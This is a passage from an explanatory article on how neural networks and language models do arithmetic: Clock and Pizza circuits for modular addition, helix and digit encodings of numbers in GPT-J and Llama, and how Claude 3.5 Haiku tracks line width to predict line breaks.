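where *φ* runs once round the circle and sets the neuron's preferred direction. The length factor stands outside the integral because it is the same for every neuron on the circle. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve, the way a student might estimate an integral by hand. In the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5 percent. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks in all. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and for 82 percent of the circles in these networks the errors stayed below 10 percent.

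In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same doubling in a simpler network that has no attention and adds modulo 23. After training, they replaced its ReLU with other functions. With |*x*| or *x*², the network still answered every question correctly, but with *x* or *x*³, its accuracy fell to about 4 percent, the level of random guessing.

The doubling explains why. Neurons that prefer 30° and 210° push towards the same answers, because both angles double to 60°, but they receive opposite inputs. Under *x* or *x*³ their responses have opposite signs and cancel, whereas under |*x*| or *x*² they reinforce each other. The result for *x*² also makes the two algorithms less distinct, because a network that adds first can still end up multiplying. Squaring cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*) produces, among other terms, the product cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*),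 which the Clock uses.

### Inputs on opposite sides

The pair 10 + 4 in the table has no direction because 10 and 4 lie on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre. The same happens to 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, whose sums are 8, 10 and 0. Since all these pairs have the same average, no later layer can recover their sums from this circle.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle, but some are close enough that a little noise can change the answer. Other circles help because the angle between consecutive numbers is different on each. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the formula puts the averages at distances of 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34 from the three centres. The first circle therefore provides almost no information about their sum, but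 the other two still can.

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings, the network's accuracy was 32.8 percent overall and zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, its overall accuracy was 91.4 percent. A network with ordinary attention, which they classed as a Clock, reached 100 percent with three circles. Its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

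He and colleagues calculated how well such a vote works when every possible frequency contributes equally. The output peaks at the correct answer, but the length factor also produces two false peaks, half as high, at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 8 + 6 modulo 23, the main peak is at 14 and the false ones are at 16 and 12. Because the correct answer has the highest peak, larger output weights increase the probability the network assigns to it.

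Another, more specific repair uses a second circle of twice the frequency. Modulo 12, numbers on this circle are 60° apart, so numbers opposite each other on the first circle share the same position here. For example, 1 and 7 are both at 60°, so their average keeps its full length. The opposite direction, 240°, is the position of their sum, 8, on the first circle. Similarly, 2 and 8 are both at 120°, and the opposite direction, 300°, is the position of their sum, 10, on the first circle. Output weights that apply a minus sign to the second circle therefore support the correct answer for exactly the pairs where the first circle fails.

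Zhong and colleagues found such a companion for each of the three main circles, but the companions mattered little by the end of training. Yip and colleagues found the pattern inside individual neurons. In about 84 percent of the neurons across their networks, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one.

Because of this correction, a formula that fits a network's final logits well may describe the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits of their main Pizza network, and the Clock formula fitted better, with an *R*² of 0.98 against 0.86. When they isolated the contribution of the absolute values in the ReLU, the Pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85. Zhong and colleagues had avoided the problem by isolating each main circle before fitting, and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula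 about 75 percent.

### Two measures that separate the algorithms

Zhong and colleagues wanted to sort large numbers of networks automatically, so they turned two differences between the algorithms into measures.

*Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in the embeddings of the two inputs, *a* and *b*. For a candidate answer *c*, the gradient of its logit with respect to an embedding shows how the logit responds to a small change in each direction. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for *a* and *b*, averaged over 100 random choices of *a*, *b* and *c*. A Pizza network adds the embeddings first, so the same small change to either one has the same effect and the cosine is 1. In a Clock network, the effect of changing the embedding of *a* depends on *b*. On an ideal Clock circle, the cosine is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)), which is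 0.5 for 8 and 6 modulo 12 and averages zero over all pairs.

*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. It is the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The measure ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 for a single ideal Pizza circle, because the correct logit depends only on the difference. A value near 1 means that the difference hardly matters, as in a Clock.

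The network with fixed attention had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37 percent and a distance irrelevance of 0.17. The one with ordinary attention had 33.36 percent and 0.85. The first network is close to the Pizza ideal on both measures. The second is clearly different, but its gradient symmetricity is still well above the zero of an ideal Clock.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with settings between fixed and ordinary attention. Pizza dominated when attention was mostly fixed. Clock dominated once attention was close enough to ordinary, and this threshold was higher for wider networks. Some networks fell between Pizza and Clock. Even with ordinary attention, one network with a width of 1,024 met both criteria for Pizza.

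In the main experiments, only about 34 percent of the one-layer networks had clearly circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 percent of the networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

### Does the division hold up?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention learn essentially the same algorithm. They trained 703 one-layer networks of each of four designs to add modulo 59. One design had fixed attention, and another had ordinary attention. A third had no attention and added the two embeddings directly, and a fourth placed the embeddings side by side, so that only the neurons mixed them.

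Their analysis starts from the total that reaches a neuron before its nonlinearity. They model this total as two waves, one for each input:

cos(*wa* + *φ*₁) + cos(*wb* + *φ*₂).

If the phases *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one circle together receive only the sum of the two points. Over all pairs, these sums fill a flat disc, as the Pizza averages do. If the phases vary independently, the neurons receive both points in full, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock circle, in which *a* + *b* is already computed, cannot occur at this stage in either case.

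To see which case applies, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded the pair of inputs that activates each neuron most. Equal phases put this pair on the diagonal where *a* = *b*. The pairs clustered around the diagonal in the designs with fixed attention, ordinary attention and direct addition, but spread widely in the side-by-side design. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, fixed and ordinary attention were about 0.03 apart, while ordinary attention and the side-by-side design were 0.17 apart.

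The most direct challenge to the Clock came from networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both their Pizza and their Clock, two directions explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the input to the neurons of one circle, and the points formed a disc. Counting loops gave a similar result. A disc has no loops, a circle has one and a torus has two. Networks with one to three layers, under both attention designs, mostly had discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers.

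The same paper's appendices give reasons not to drop the distinction entirely. Gradient symmetricity still separated the two attention designs fairly well, with a distance of 0.78 between their distributions, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance, but neither measure could classify every network. In the networks with ordinary attention, some neurons received a wave in *a* + *b* as well as the two separate waves, so the attention had already done some multiplying. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention here as a weak nonlinearity.

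These networks therefore do not fall into two separate kinds, at least for these designs. Clock and Pizza remain useful as descriptions of two routes from a pair of angles to the angle of their sum. The trained networks mostly add the points first and then do the doubling in the neurons, though those with ordinary attention do a varying part of the multiplication earlier. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, still describe the standard transformer as a Clock. Removing the main frequencies cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in each of their 100 networks, but this test does not distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, which would also lose accuracy.

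### Which relations the circle has to preserve

Both routes use the input circle as an encoding of a variable, although its shape doesn't show which route a network takes. A Clock's scores depend only on *a* + *b*, as the use criterion requires. A single Pizza circle meets the criterion less closely. Its highest-scoring answer depends on the sum, but the strength of its scores also depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, and when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle, no answer scores highest. The other circles largely compensate for this, so the network as a whole comes much closer to meeting the criterion than any one circle does.

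A rival description uses categories. A neuron with a preferred direction responds to a particular group of numbers, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes such neurons as detectors of approximate cosets, or sets of evenly spaced numbers. But the doubling works only because the neurons' responses are graded and their output directions follow from their input directions. If we shuffled the numbers on the circle and left the other weights unchanged, both routes would give wrong sums.

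The numbers need not be in their usual order around the circle, however. On the circle of frequency 14 modulo 113, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, but adding angles still gives the correct sums. Riemenschneider and Frank counted 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers modulo 113 that leave every addition correct.

They showed that this freedom affects what networks learn. They trained a single transformer on two artificial languages, each with its own symbols for the numbers from 0 to 112. When the only task was addition, the network stored the answers for the two languages in closely overlapping parts of the activation space, but the directions for the same number were unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.015. Adding a second task, naming the larger of two numbers, raised the cosine to 0.843. Unlike addition, this task depends on the usual order of the numbers, and only one labelling satisfies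 both tasks. A control that repeated the addition task under another name left as many relabellings open as addition alone.

An analysis of shape can easily miss a circle if it puts the numbers in the wrong order. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because they arranged the numbers for addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. If the numbers go round the circle in the order of their exponents, as 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, then multiplication becomes the addition of angles. In this order, a few frequencies were enough to describe the embeddings, and the neurons fell into clear groups, one for each frequency.

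## Adding numbers on a helix in language models

Modular addition fits on a circle because its results wrap around, but ordinary sums keep growing. A language model has to compute them with the same layers it uses for text. Kantamneni and Tegmark investigated how three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, do this. They used all 10,000 sums *a* + *b* with both numbers between 0 and 99. Each model treats every number in these sums, including the answer, as a single token, so it can't write the answer digit by digit. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent.

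### The helix formula

GPT-J's encoding of numbers has a straight direction as well as cycles. After the model's first layer, the activations for 0 to 99 vary most along a direction that follows the size of the number almost linearly. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined this direction with the cycles in one formula:

*h*(*a*) = **C** *B*(*a*)

*B*(*a*) = (*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), …, cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)).

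*B*(*a*) is a list of nine numbers: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each column of the matrix **C** is the direction in activation space for one of these numbers, found by linear regression on the model's activations. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, on which a point circles an axis while moving along it. The point moves around four circles at different speeds when there are four periods, and the circles share the same axis.

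If a model adds two numbers on this helix, it adds each part of the encoding separately. For 14 + 28, the parts are as follows.

| Part of the helix | 14 | 28 | Sum | What the sum determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight direction | 14 | 28 | 42 | rough size |
| Period 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | the answer is even |
| Period 5 | 288° | 216° | 144° | remainder 2 after division by 5 |
| Period 10 | 144° | 288° | 72° | last digit 2 |
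| Period 100 | 50.4° | 100.8° | 151.2° | last two digits 42 |

This method has no separate step for carrying, since the angle on the period-100 circle passes directly from the thirties into the forties. The straight direction is still necessary because 42 and 142 fall at the same point on all four circles.

In principle, a model could add with the straight direction alone, but it would need great precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers with an *R*² of 0.997, added positions along it and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 percent of the time. They suggest that models use circles to protect against small errors.

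A formula with nine terms might fit almost anything, so they also fitted it to the numbers in random order. The resulting helix had no effect when they wrote it into the model. A helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers in their correct order worked for the remaining 20 percent. To test continuity, they left out all numbers ending in 3 and fitted a helix with period 100 to the rest. The missing numbers fell roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. These results support the idea that numbers up to 99 lie on a feature manifold. GPT-J seems to encode three-digit numbers differently, since the main direction of variation has a sharp break at 100.

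### Writing the helix into the model

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by patching its activations. For example, replacing the activation at "61" in 61 + 28 with the activation at "14" in 14 + 28 should raise the logit for 42. Patching in the full activation gives the maximum rise to expect. They compared this with the rise from patching in a point calculated by the helix formula, and from patching in only the activation's first nine principal components, the nine directions that capture most of its variation.

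They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the average rise at the layer where each replacement worked best.

| Task | Full activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* ÷ 5, without the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of *a* after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
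| *x* in *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the formula recovered most of the effect and did better than the nine directions that best fit the activations. The four circles without the straight direction reached 6.83, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix reached only 3.09. Removing the helix's directions from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

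The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for *x*. The last result is surprising because the model only has to copy *a*. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the encoding probably has structure that the formula leaves out, but remained confident that GPT-J uses the helix for addition.

### From two helices to one

GPT-J produces its answer at the equals sign, so a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, first copies the helices of *a* and *b* there. Patching 20 of the model's 448 heads achieved 83.9 percent of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 do this copying. Five others, mostly in late layers, pass the helix of the sum on to the output, and the remaining four do some of both.

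The MLPs perform most of the remaining computation. Those in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of *a* + *b*, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found this division by measuring how much of each MLP's effect reached the output directly. The earlier MLPs acted mainly through later components, and the helix of *a* + *b* fit their outputs better with each layer. From layer 19 on, more of the MLPs' effect reached the logits directly. At some layers, the nine-term helix of *a* + *b* captured the activation at the equals sign better than 27 principal components did.

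The same split appears in single neurons. About one percent of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough to answer 80 percent of the prompts when all other neurons had their average values. For each of these neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the total input before the nonlinearity as a sum of lines and waves:

*N*(*a*, *b*) = Σ_t [*c*_t *t* + Σ_T *c*_{T,t} cos(2π(*t* − *d*_{T,t})/*T*)],

where *t* stands in turn for *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and *T* for the four periods. The constants *c* set the strength of each term, and the constants *d* set the value at which each wave peaks. When they replaced the real inputs with these fits, the model kept roughly 75 percent of the performance it had with the real ones. In layers 14 to 18, the fits relied mainly on the terms in *a* and *b*. In later layers, the terms in *a* + *b* dominated.

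Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities of the Clock algorithm between these two stages, but they could not isolate that calculation. Their claim that GPT-J adds angles is therefore based on the inputs and outputs of MLPs 14 to 18.

A look-up table could have the same inputs and outputs. If a separate neuron detected each of the 100 pairs of last digits and added the stored period-10 point for the last digit of their sum, the result would also be the period-10 circle for *a* + *b*. A full table for the period-100 circle would need 10,000 entries, but neurons that respond to ranges of numbers could approximate it with far fewer. In the small networks that add modulo 59, Yip and colleagues could rule out such a table because a single rule related the neurons' output angles to their input angles. Nobody has shown a comparable rule in GPT-J.

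The evidence is weaker still for Llama3.1-8B, the best of the three at addition. Its numbers fit a helix, but the helix of the sum had less effect than in the other two models. Llama's MLP neurons multiply two values computed separately from the residual stream, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this also lets the model add in other ways.

### Many small detectors

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) had already proposed a different explanation, that a model adds with a "bag of heuristics". This is a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and favour the answers that fit it. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range, so for 226 − 68 it supports 158 along with its neighbours. Other neurons respond when a result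 leaves a certain remainder or an operand has certain digits. The right answer is the only one that nearly all the responding neurons support.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B on the four basic arithmetic operations, with operands from 0 to 300. Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, these components alone preserved 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. About 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, were enough in each of the later MLPs.

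To classify a neuron, they listed all the prompts that a heuristic should cover, such as every sum whose result is even. They then made an equally long list of the prompts on which the neuron was most active or, for heuristics about results, contributed most to the correct answer. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60 percent, they counted the neuron as an instance of the heuristic. By this test, 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation in Llama3-8B matched at least one heuristic.

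Nikankin and colleagues then used ablations to test whether the heuristics mattered. When they switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts that type covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and it fell less on other prompts. They attribute the remaining accuracy to several types of neuron supporting each answer. In another experiment, they selected the neurons whose heuristics applied to each individual prompt. Removing 25 such neurons per layer from Pythia-6.9B brought its accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, starting with the earliest at which the model was good at arithmetic.

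Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. They accepted an earlier finding that language models use Fourier features to add, but as one part of a mechanism that includes many other kinds of feature. If they are right, most components that read the number code detect categories of numbers. Range detectors depend on the order of the numbers, but they don't perform addition.

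### What each account predicts for a neuron

The two accounts can describe the same neuron. For example, a neuron's input might be a wave in *a* + *b* with period 5 and a peak at 44. If the neuron subtracts 0.5 and applies a ReLU, its output is:

| Sum | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input wave | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron's output is positive only for sums that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. It responds to an angle, but it would score perfectly as a remainder detector under Nikankin and colleagues' classification if it also favours the matching answers. So their 91 percent figure doesn't rule out the helix.

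The input before the nonlinearity is more informative, because the helix account predicts that it rises and falls as a smooth wave. If a neuron's input were instead 1 for a remainder of 4 after division by 5 and 0 otherwise, a wave with period 5 would explain only half of its variance. The rest would require a wave with period 2.5, which the helix formula doesn't include. The fits to GPT-J's neurons are therefore evidence for waves, although other patterns could account for the missing quarter of the performance.

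Range detectors allow a sharper test. All four periods of the helix divide 100, so adding 100 to a number changes only the straight direction. A neuron that reads this helix and responds to results from 150 to 180 should respond similarly to 50–80 and 250–280. The straight direction can strengthen the response toward one end of the scale but can't limit it to the middle range, so a neuron that responds only there needs something besides these nine terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums stop at 198, so a range has at most one copy, which the straight direction can suppress. Nikankin and colleagues' larger numbers suit this test better, but because of GPT-J's break at 100, a failure there would not refute the helix for two-digit sums.

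The accounts also differ over how a neuron's output relates to its input. If the model computes with angles, a single rule should relate the two across many neurons, whereas if it uses a collection of heuristics, training can set each neuron's relation separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark found partial agreement with such a rule in GPT-J. When a neuron's input varied periodically with the sum, its effects on the logits of possible answers often had the same period, but simple trigonometric functions did not describe these effects well.

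GPT-J's addition errors are consistent with encoding a number either as a variable or as a set of properties. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were exactly 10 too small and 27.9 percent were exactly 10 too large. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too small were no more common when the last digits required a carry. They then found that the model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the answers 10 above and 10 below the right one also get high logits. A model with reliable detectors for the last digit and weak detectors for the number's range would make the same errors.

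### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers at a time and found that most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Such errors suggest that models may encode digits separately. Levy and Geva then trained probes to place each digit of a number on its own circle with ten positions. The probes recovered every digit for 91 percent of unseen numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number recovered less than 1 percent.

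The helix varies smoothly with the number, so 19 and 20 are only 3.6° apart on its circle with period 100. A circle for the tens digit would instead divide the numbers into groups of ten, with 10 through 19 at one point and 20 at the next, 36° away.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which should change that digit by 5. For example, rotating the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number 10 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the digit, and came close in about half the cases. A random number would be right 0.1 percent of the time, so the circles do affect the output. But half a turn always leads to another digit's position, so the test can't distinguish a mechanism that detects digits from one that measures angles. Adding zero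 also only requires the model to copy the number.

Wave-like number codes are common in language models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in every model. Probes built from sine waves recovered numbers from ordinary sentences with more than 90 percent accuracy in most cases, and a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the other middle layers.

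These results describe how numbers are encoded, but strong frequencies alone may not show how the model uses that encoding. Any code for the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so even one that places the ten digits at arbitrary points can produce cycles with periods 10, 5 and 2. Štefánik and colleagues found that making the waves more regular inside a model could reduce its arithmetic errors. This suggests that later layers depend on the waves, but a category read-out would also make fewer mistakes if the categories were easier to distinguish.

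### Swapping one digit of the answer

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested whether models also add digit by digit. They looked for MLP neurons whose activity depended on the digits at one position, such as the 7 and 1 in the units of 347 + 231. They then replaced the activity of just these neurons with their activity on another sum, such as 261 + 512. If the neurons control the units digit, this should change the answer from 578 to 573, because 261 + 512 is 773.

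The swap often changed only the intended digit. The table shows how often it did so in additions without carrying.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

All three models treat numbers of this size as single tokens, so the network itself must divide them into digits. The lower rates in the 70-billion-weight model may mean that it spreads the computation more widely or relies more on other methods. The neuron groups are also far too large to be a compact circuit. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3 percent of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them.

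Like most swaps between real inputs, this one can't distinguish rotation from look-up. An experiment with carrying by Baeumel and colleagues is more informative. They ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity on 347 + 415 = 762. In the second sum, 7 + 5 = 12, so the units digit becomes 2 and 1 is carried to the tens. After such swaps, the model's preferred answer kept the old tens digit, which here gives 572. The answer with the carry, 582, gained much less.

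If the untouched neurons had encoded only a position near 578 on a smooth scale, 582 would have been the better match, because it is four away and 572 is six away. In other sums the number without the carry is closer, so closeness does not consistently favour that number. The tendency to keep the old digit suggests that the tens neurons encode the digit 7 as a category, which supports a digit code over the period-100 circle. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that carries probably depend on a separate mechanism.

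Baeumel and colleagues also suggested that Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics may be parts of a more organised method that works on each digit. In a small sample of neurons from Llama 3 8B, one that responded to results from 900 to 999 belonged to their hundreds group, and one that responded to even results belonged to their units group. They compared this with earlier work on the larger model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one pathway estimates the size of a sum and another determines its last digit. Llama3.1-8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for sums and for questions about months and weekdays, according to research summarised in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026).

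The available evidence on the largest models of 2025 comes from their answers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several of them to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9 percent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 percent by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 percent by GPT-5. In one, the model shifted one number sideways before adding. Claude Opus 4.1 typically shifted it by three digits and Gemini 2.5 Pro by one, which Bie and colleagues attribute to how each model splits numbers into tokens. Models adding numbers this long therefore have to align them, which isn't necessary when each number is one token.

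The other kind of mistake occurred in columns that added up to 9 or 10, just below or at the threshold for a carry. A model that compared a graded total with that threshold would make mistakes in exactly these columns. So would a model that looked up each pair of digits correctly but made an error in the carry from the column to the right, since a difference of one turns 9 into 10 or 10 into 9.

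## Comparing magnitudes: how a model knows when a line is full

An adder has to compare a column's total with a fixed threshold to carry correctly. Language models have to make a harder comparison when they continue text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, source code or court rulings. Before each word, the model has to predict whether the word still fits on the line or a line break comes first. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

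The prompt doesn't state the line width, and tokens aren't labeled with their length in characters. The model therefore has to work out the number of characters so far in the current line, the width of the earlier lines, the number of characters left, and the length of the next word. In the study's main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has reached 42, which leaves 8. The likely next word, "aluminum.", needs ten characters including the space before it, so the line should break.

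Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on ordinary prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### 150 counts on a curve

A linear probe on an early layer of Haiku predicts the number of characters so far with an *R*² of 0.985. The counts could still lie on a curve in activation space rather than a straight line, because a linear probe measures position along one direction, not how the activations vary in the others. On a helix, for example, a probe could recover the count perfectly from position along the axis, even though the points also circle the axis.

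If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, even an *R*² of 0.985 would leave a typical error of about five characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 percent of the variance in these averages. Within these six dimensions, the averages follow a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three.

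Gurnee and colleagues also analysed the activations with a sparse dictionary of 10 million features, a separately trained model that describes each activation as a combination of a few of those features. Ten of the features track the character count. Each responds to a range, such as roughly 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlap so that, for most counts, two features are active. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, and they regard the features and the curve as dual descriptions of the same encoding.

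The curve winds through six dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while all the activations stay about the same size. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A straight line would need only one, but it would either crowd neighbouring counts together or require very large activations for the largest counts.

The model's next step shifts every count along the curve by the same amount. No single linear map can do this for most tightly wound curves, but one can if the curve is made of Fourier features, because rotating each circle by an appropriate angle moves all the counts forward together. Fourier features describe Haiku's curve well, explaining at most 10 percent less variance than the same number of best-fitting directions.

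Haiku builds the curve from much cruder pieces, starting mainly with the outputs of five attention heads in the first layer. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the last line break and writes a fixed estimate of the count. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens and writes a larger estimate, which it adjusts if those tokens are longer or shorter than the average of about four characters. Gurnee and colleagues compare each head's output to a classification. The sum of the five outputs predicts the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. Components that each make a rough classification can thus together produce an encoding that later layers use as a quantity.

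### Rotating one count onto another

The token for a line break encodes the width of the line it ends. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call *boundary heads* compare this width with the current line's count to determine how much room is left.

An attention head multiplies the activation at the current token by one weight matrix and the activation at an earlier token by another. The score for the earlier token is the inner product of the two resulting vectors, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each possible count and each possible width, which gave them a direction for every value. They then multiplied these directions by the head's matrices.

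Gurnee and colleagues report that before this step, the direction for each count is closest to the direction for the equal width, but the cosine between them is only about 0.25. After it, the cosine reaches almost 1, and each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

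An example with invented numbers shows why a rotation can measure the space left. Suppose the line width and the character count both lie on a circle, with 6° per character. A width of 50 is at 300° and a count of 42 is at 252°. One head rotates the count by 30°, or five characters, to 282°. This is 18° short of the width, so the cosine is 0.95. With a width of 40 and a count of 32, the width is at 240° and the rotated count is at 222°, so the cosine is again 0.95. The cosine depends only on the difference between width and count, which is 8 in both cases. A second head rotates the count by 90°, or 15 characters.

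| Characters left | Cosine, rotation by 5 characters | Cosine, rotation by 15 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.87 |

The first head alone can't distinguish a full line from one with ten characters left, because it outputs 0.87 for both, but the second head can. Haiku's heads have the same limitation, and one of them produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left. Three boundary heads in the same layer use different offsets, and their outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve on which the remaining distances are evenly spaced.

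If each count were a single number, the inner product would multiply them. A count of 45 would score 2,250 against a width of 50 and 4,500 against a width of 100, although the second line is less than half full.

Under the use criterion, the character count is a variable for these heads because their scores depend on the difference between two values. The evidence comes from the weights of the heads that read the count, and the research on GPT-J's addition lacks evidence of this kind. A table of stored pairs could produce the same scores, but it wouldn't need to keep the same offset across line widths.

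### One boundary for every word length

The model still has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about 90 percent of the way through the network for each number of characters left and each next-token length, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a change in one quantity barely affects the coordinates of the other.

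In this arrangement, if the space left is the horizontal coordinate and the word's length is the vertical one, every word that is too long lies above the diagonal. A single straight boundary therefore separates the words that fit from those that don't in all 225 combinations. If both quantities instead increased the same coordinate, a 10-character word with 8 characters left would land on the same point as an 8-character word with 10 characters left, although only the first needs a line break.

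Gurnee and colleagues found such a boundary in three dimensions and tested it on real text. Given one position followed by a line break and one that isn't, the boundary ranks the first higher 91 percent of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku can't always predict the next word.

The researchers fitted this boundary themselves, so Haiku's later layers may not use the same one. More direct evidence comes from features that respond only when the next word is too long for the line. In the "aluminum" example, one such feature influenced the prediction more than any other feature did. Its two strongest inputs were a feature for the word "aluminum" and one that the boundary heads activate near the end of a line. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this step must be more complicated than their geometric account, for instance when a word consists of several tokens.

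### Changing the count

To test whether the model depends on the curve, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the count's main directions in one early layer. This had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

They then made the model treat the line in the "aluminum" example as longer or shorter than it was. At the last two tokens, in three neighbouring layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Doing this in only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. The same method worked for the number of characters left, using only two dimensions. All the substituted values were averages for real counts, so these experiments can't rule out a category read-out.

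In a third experiment, Gurnee and colleagues changed only the text. Some heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of changes to computer code. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, these heads attended to it as well, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

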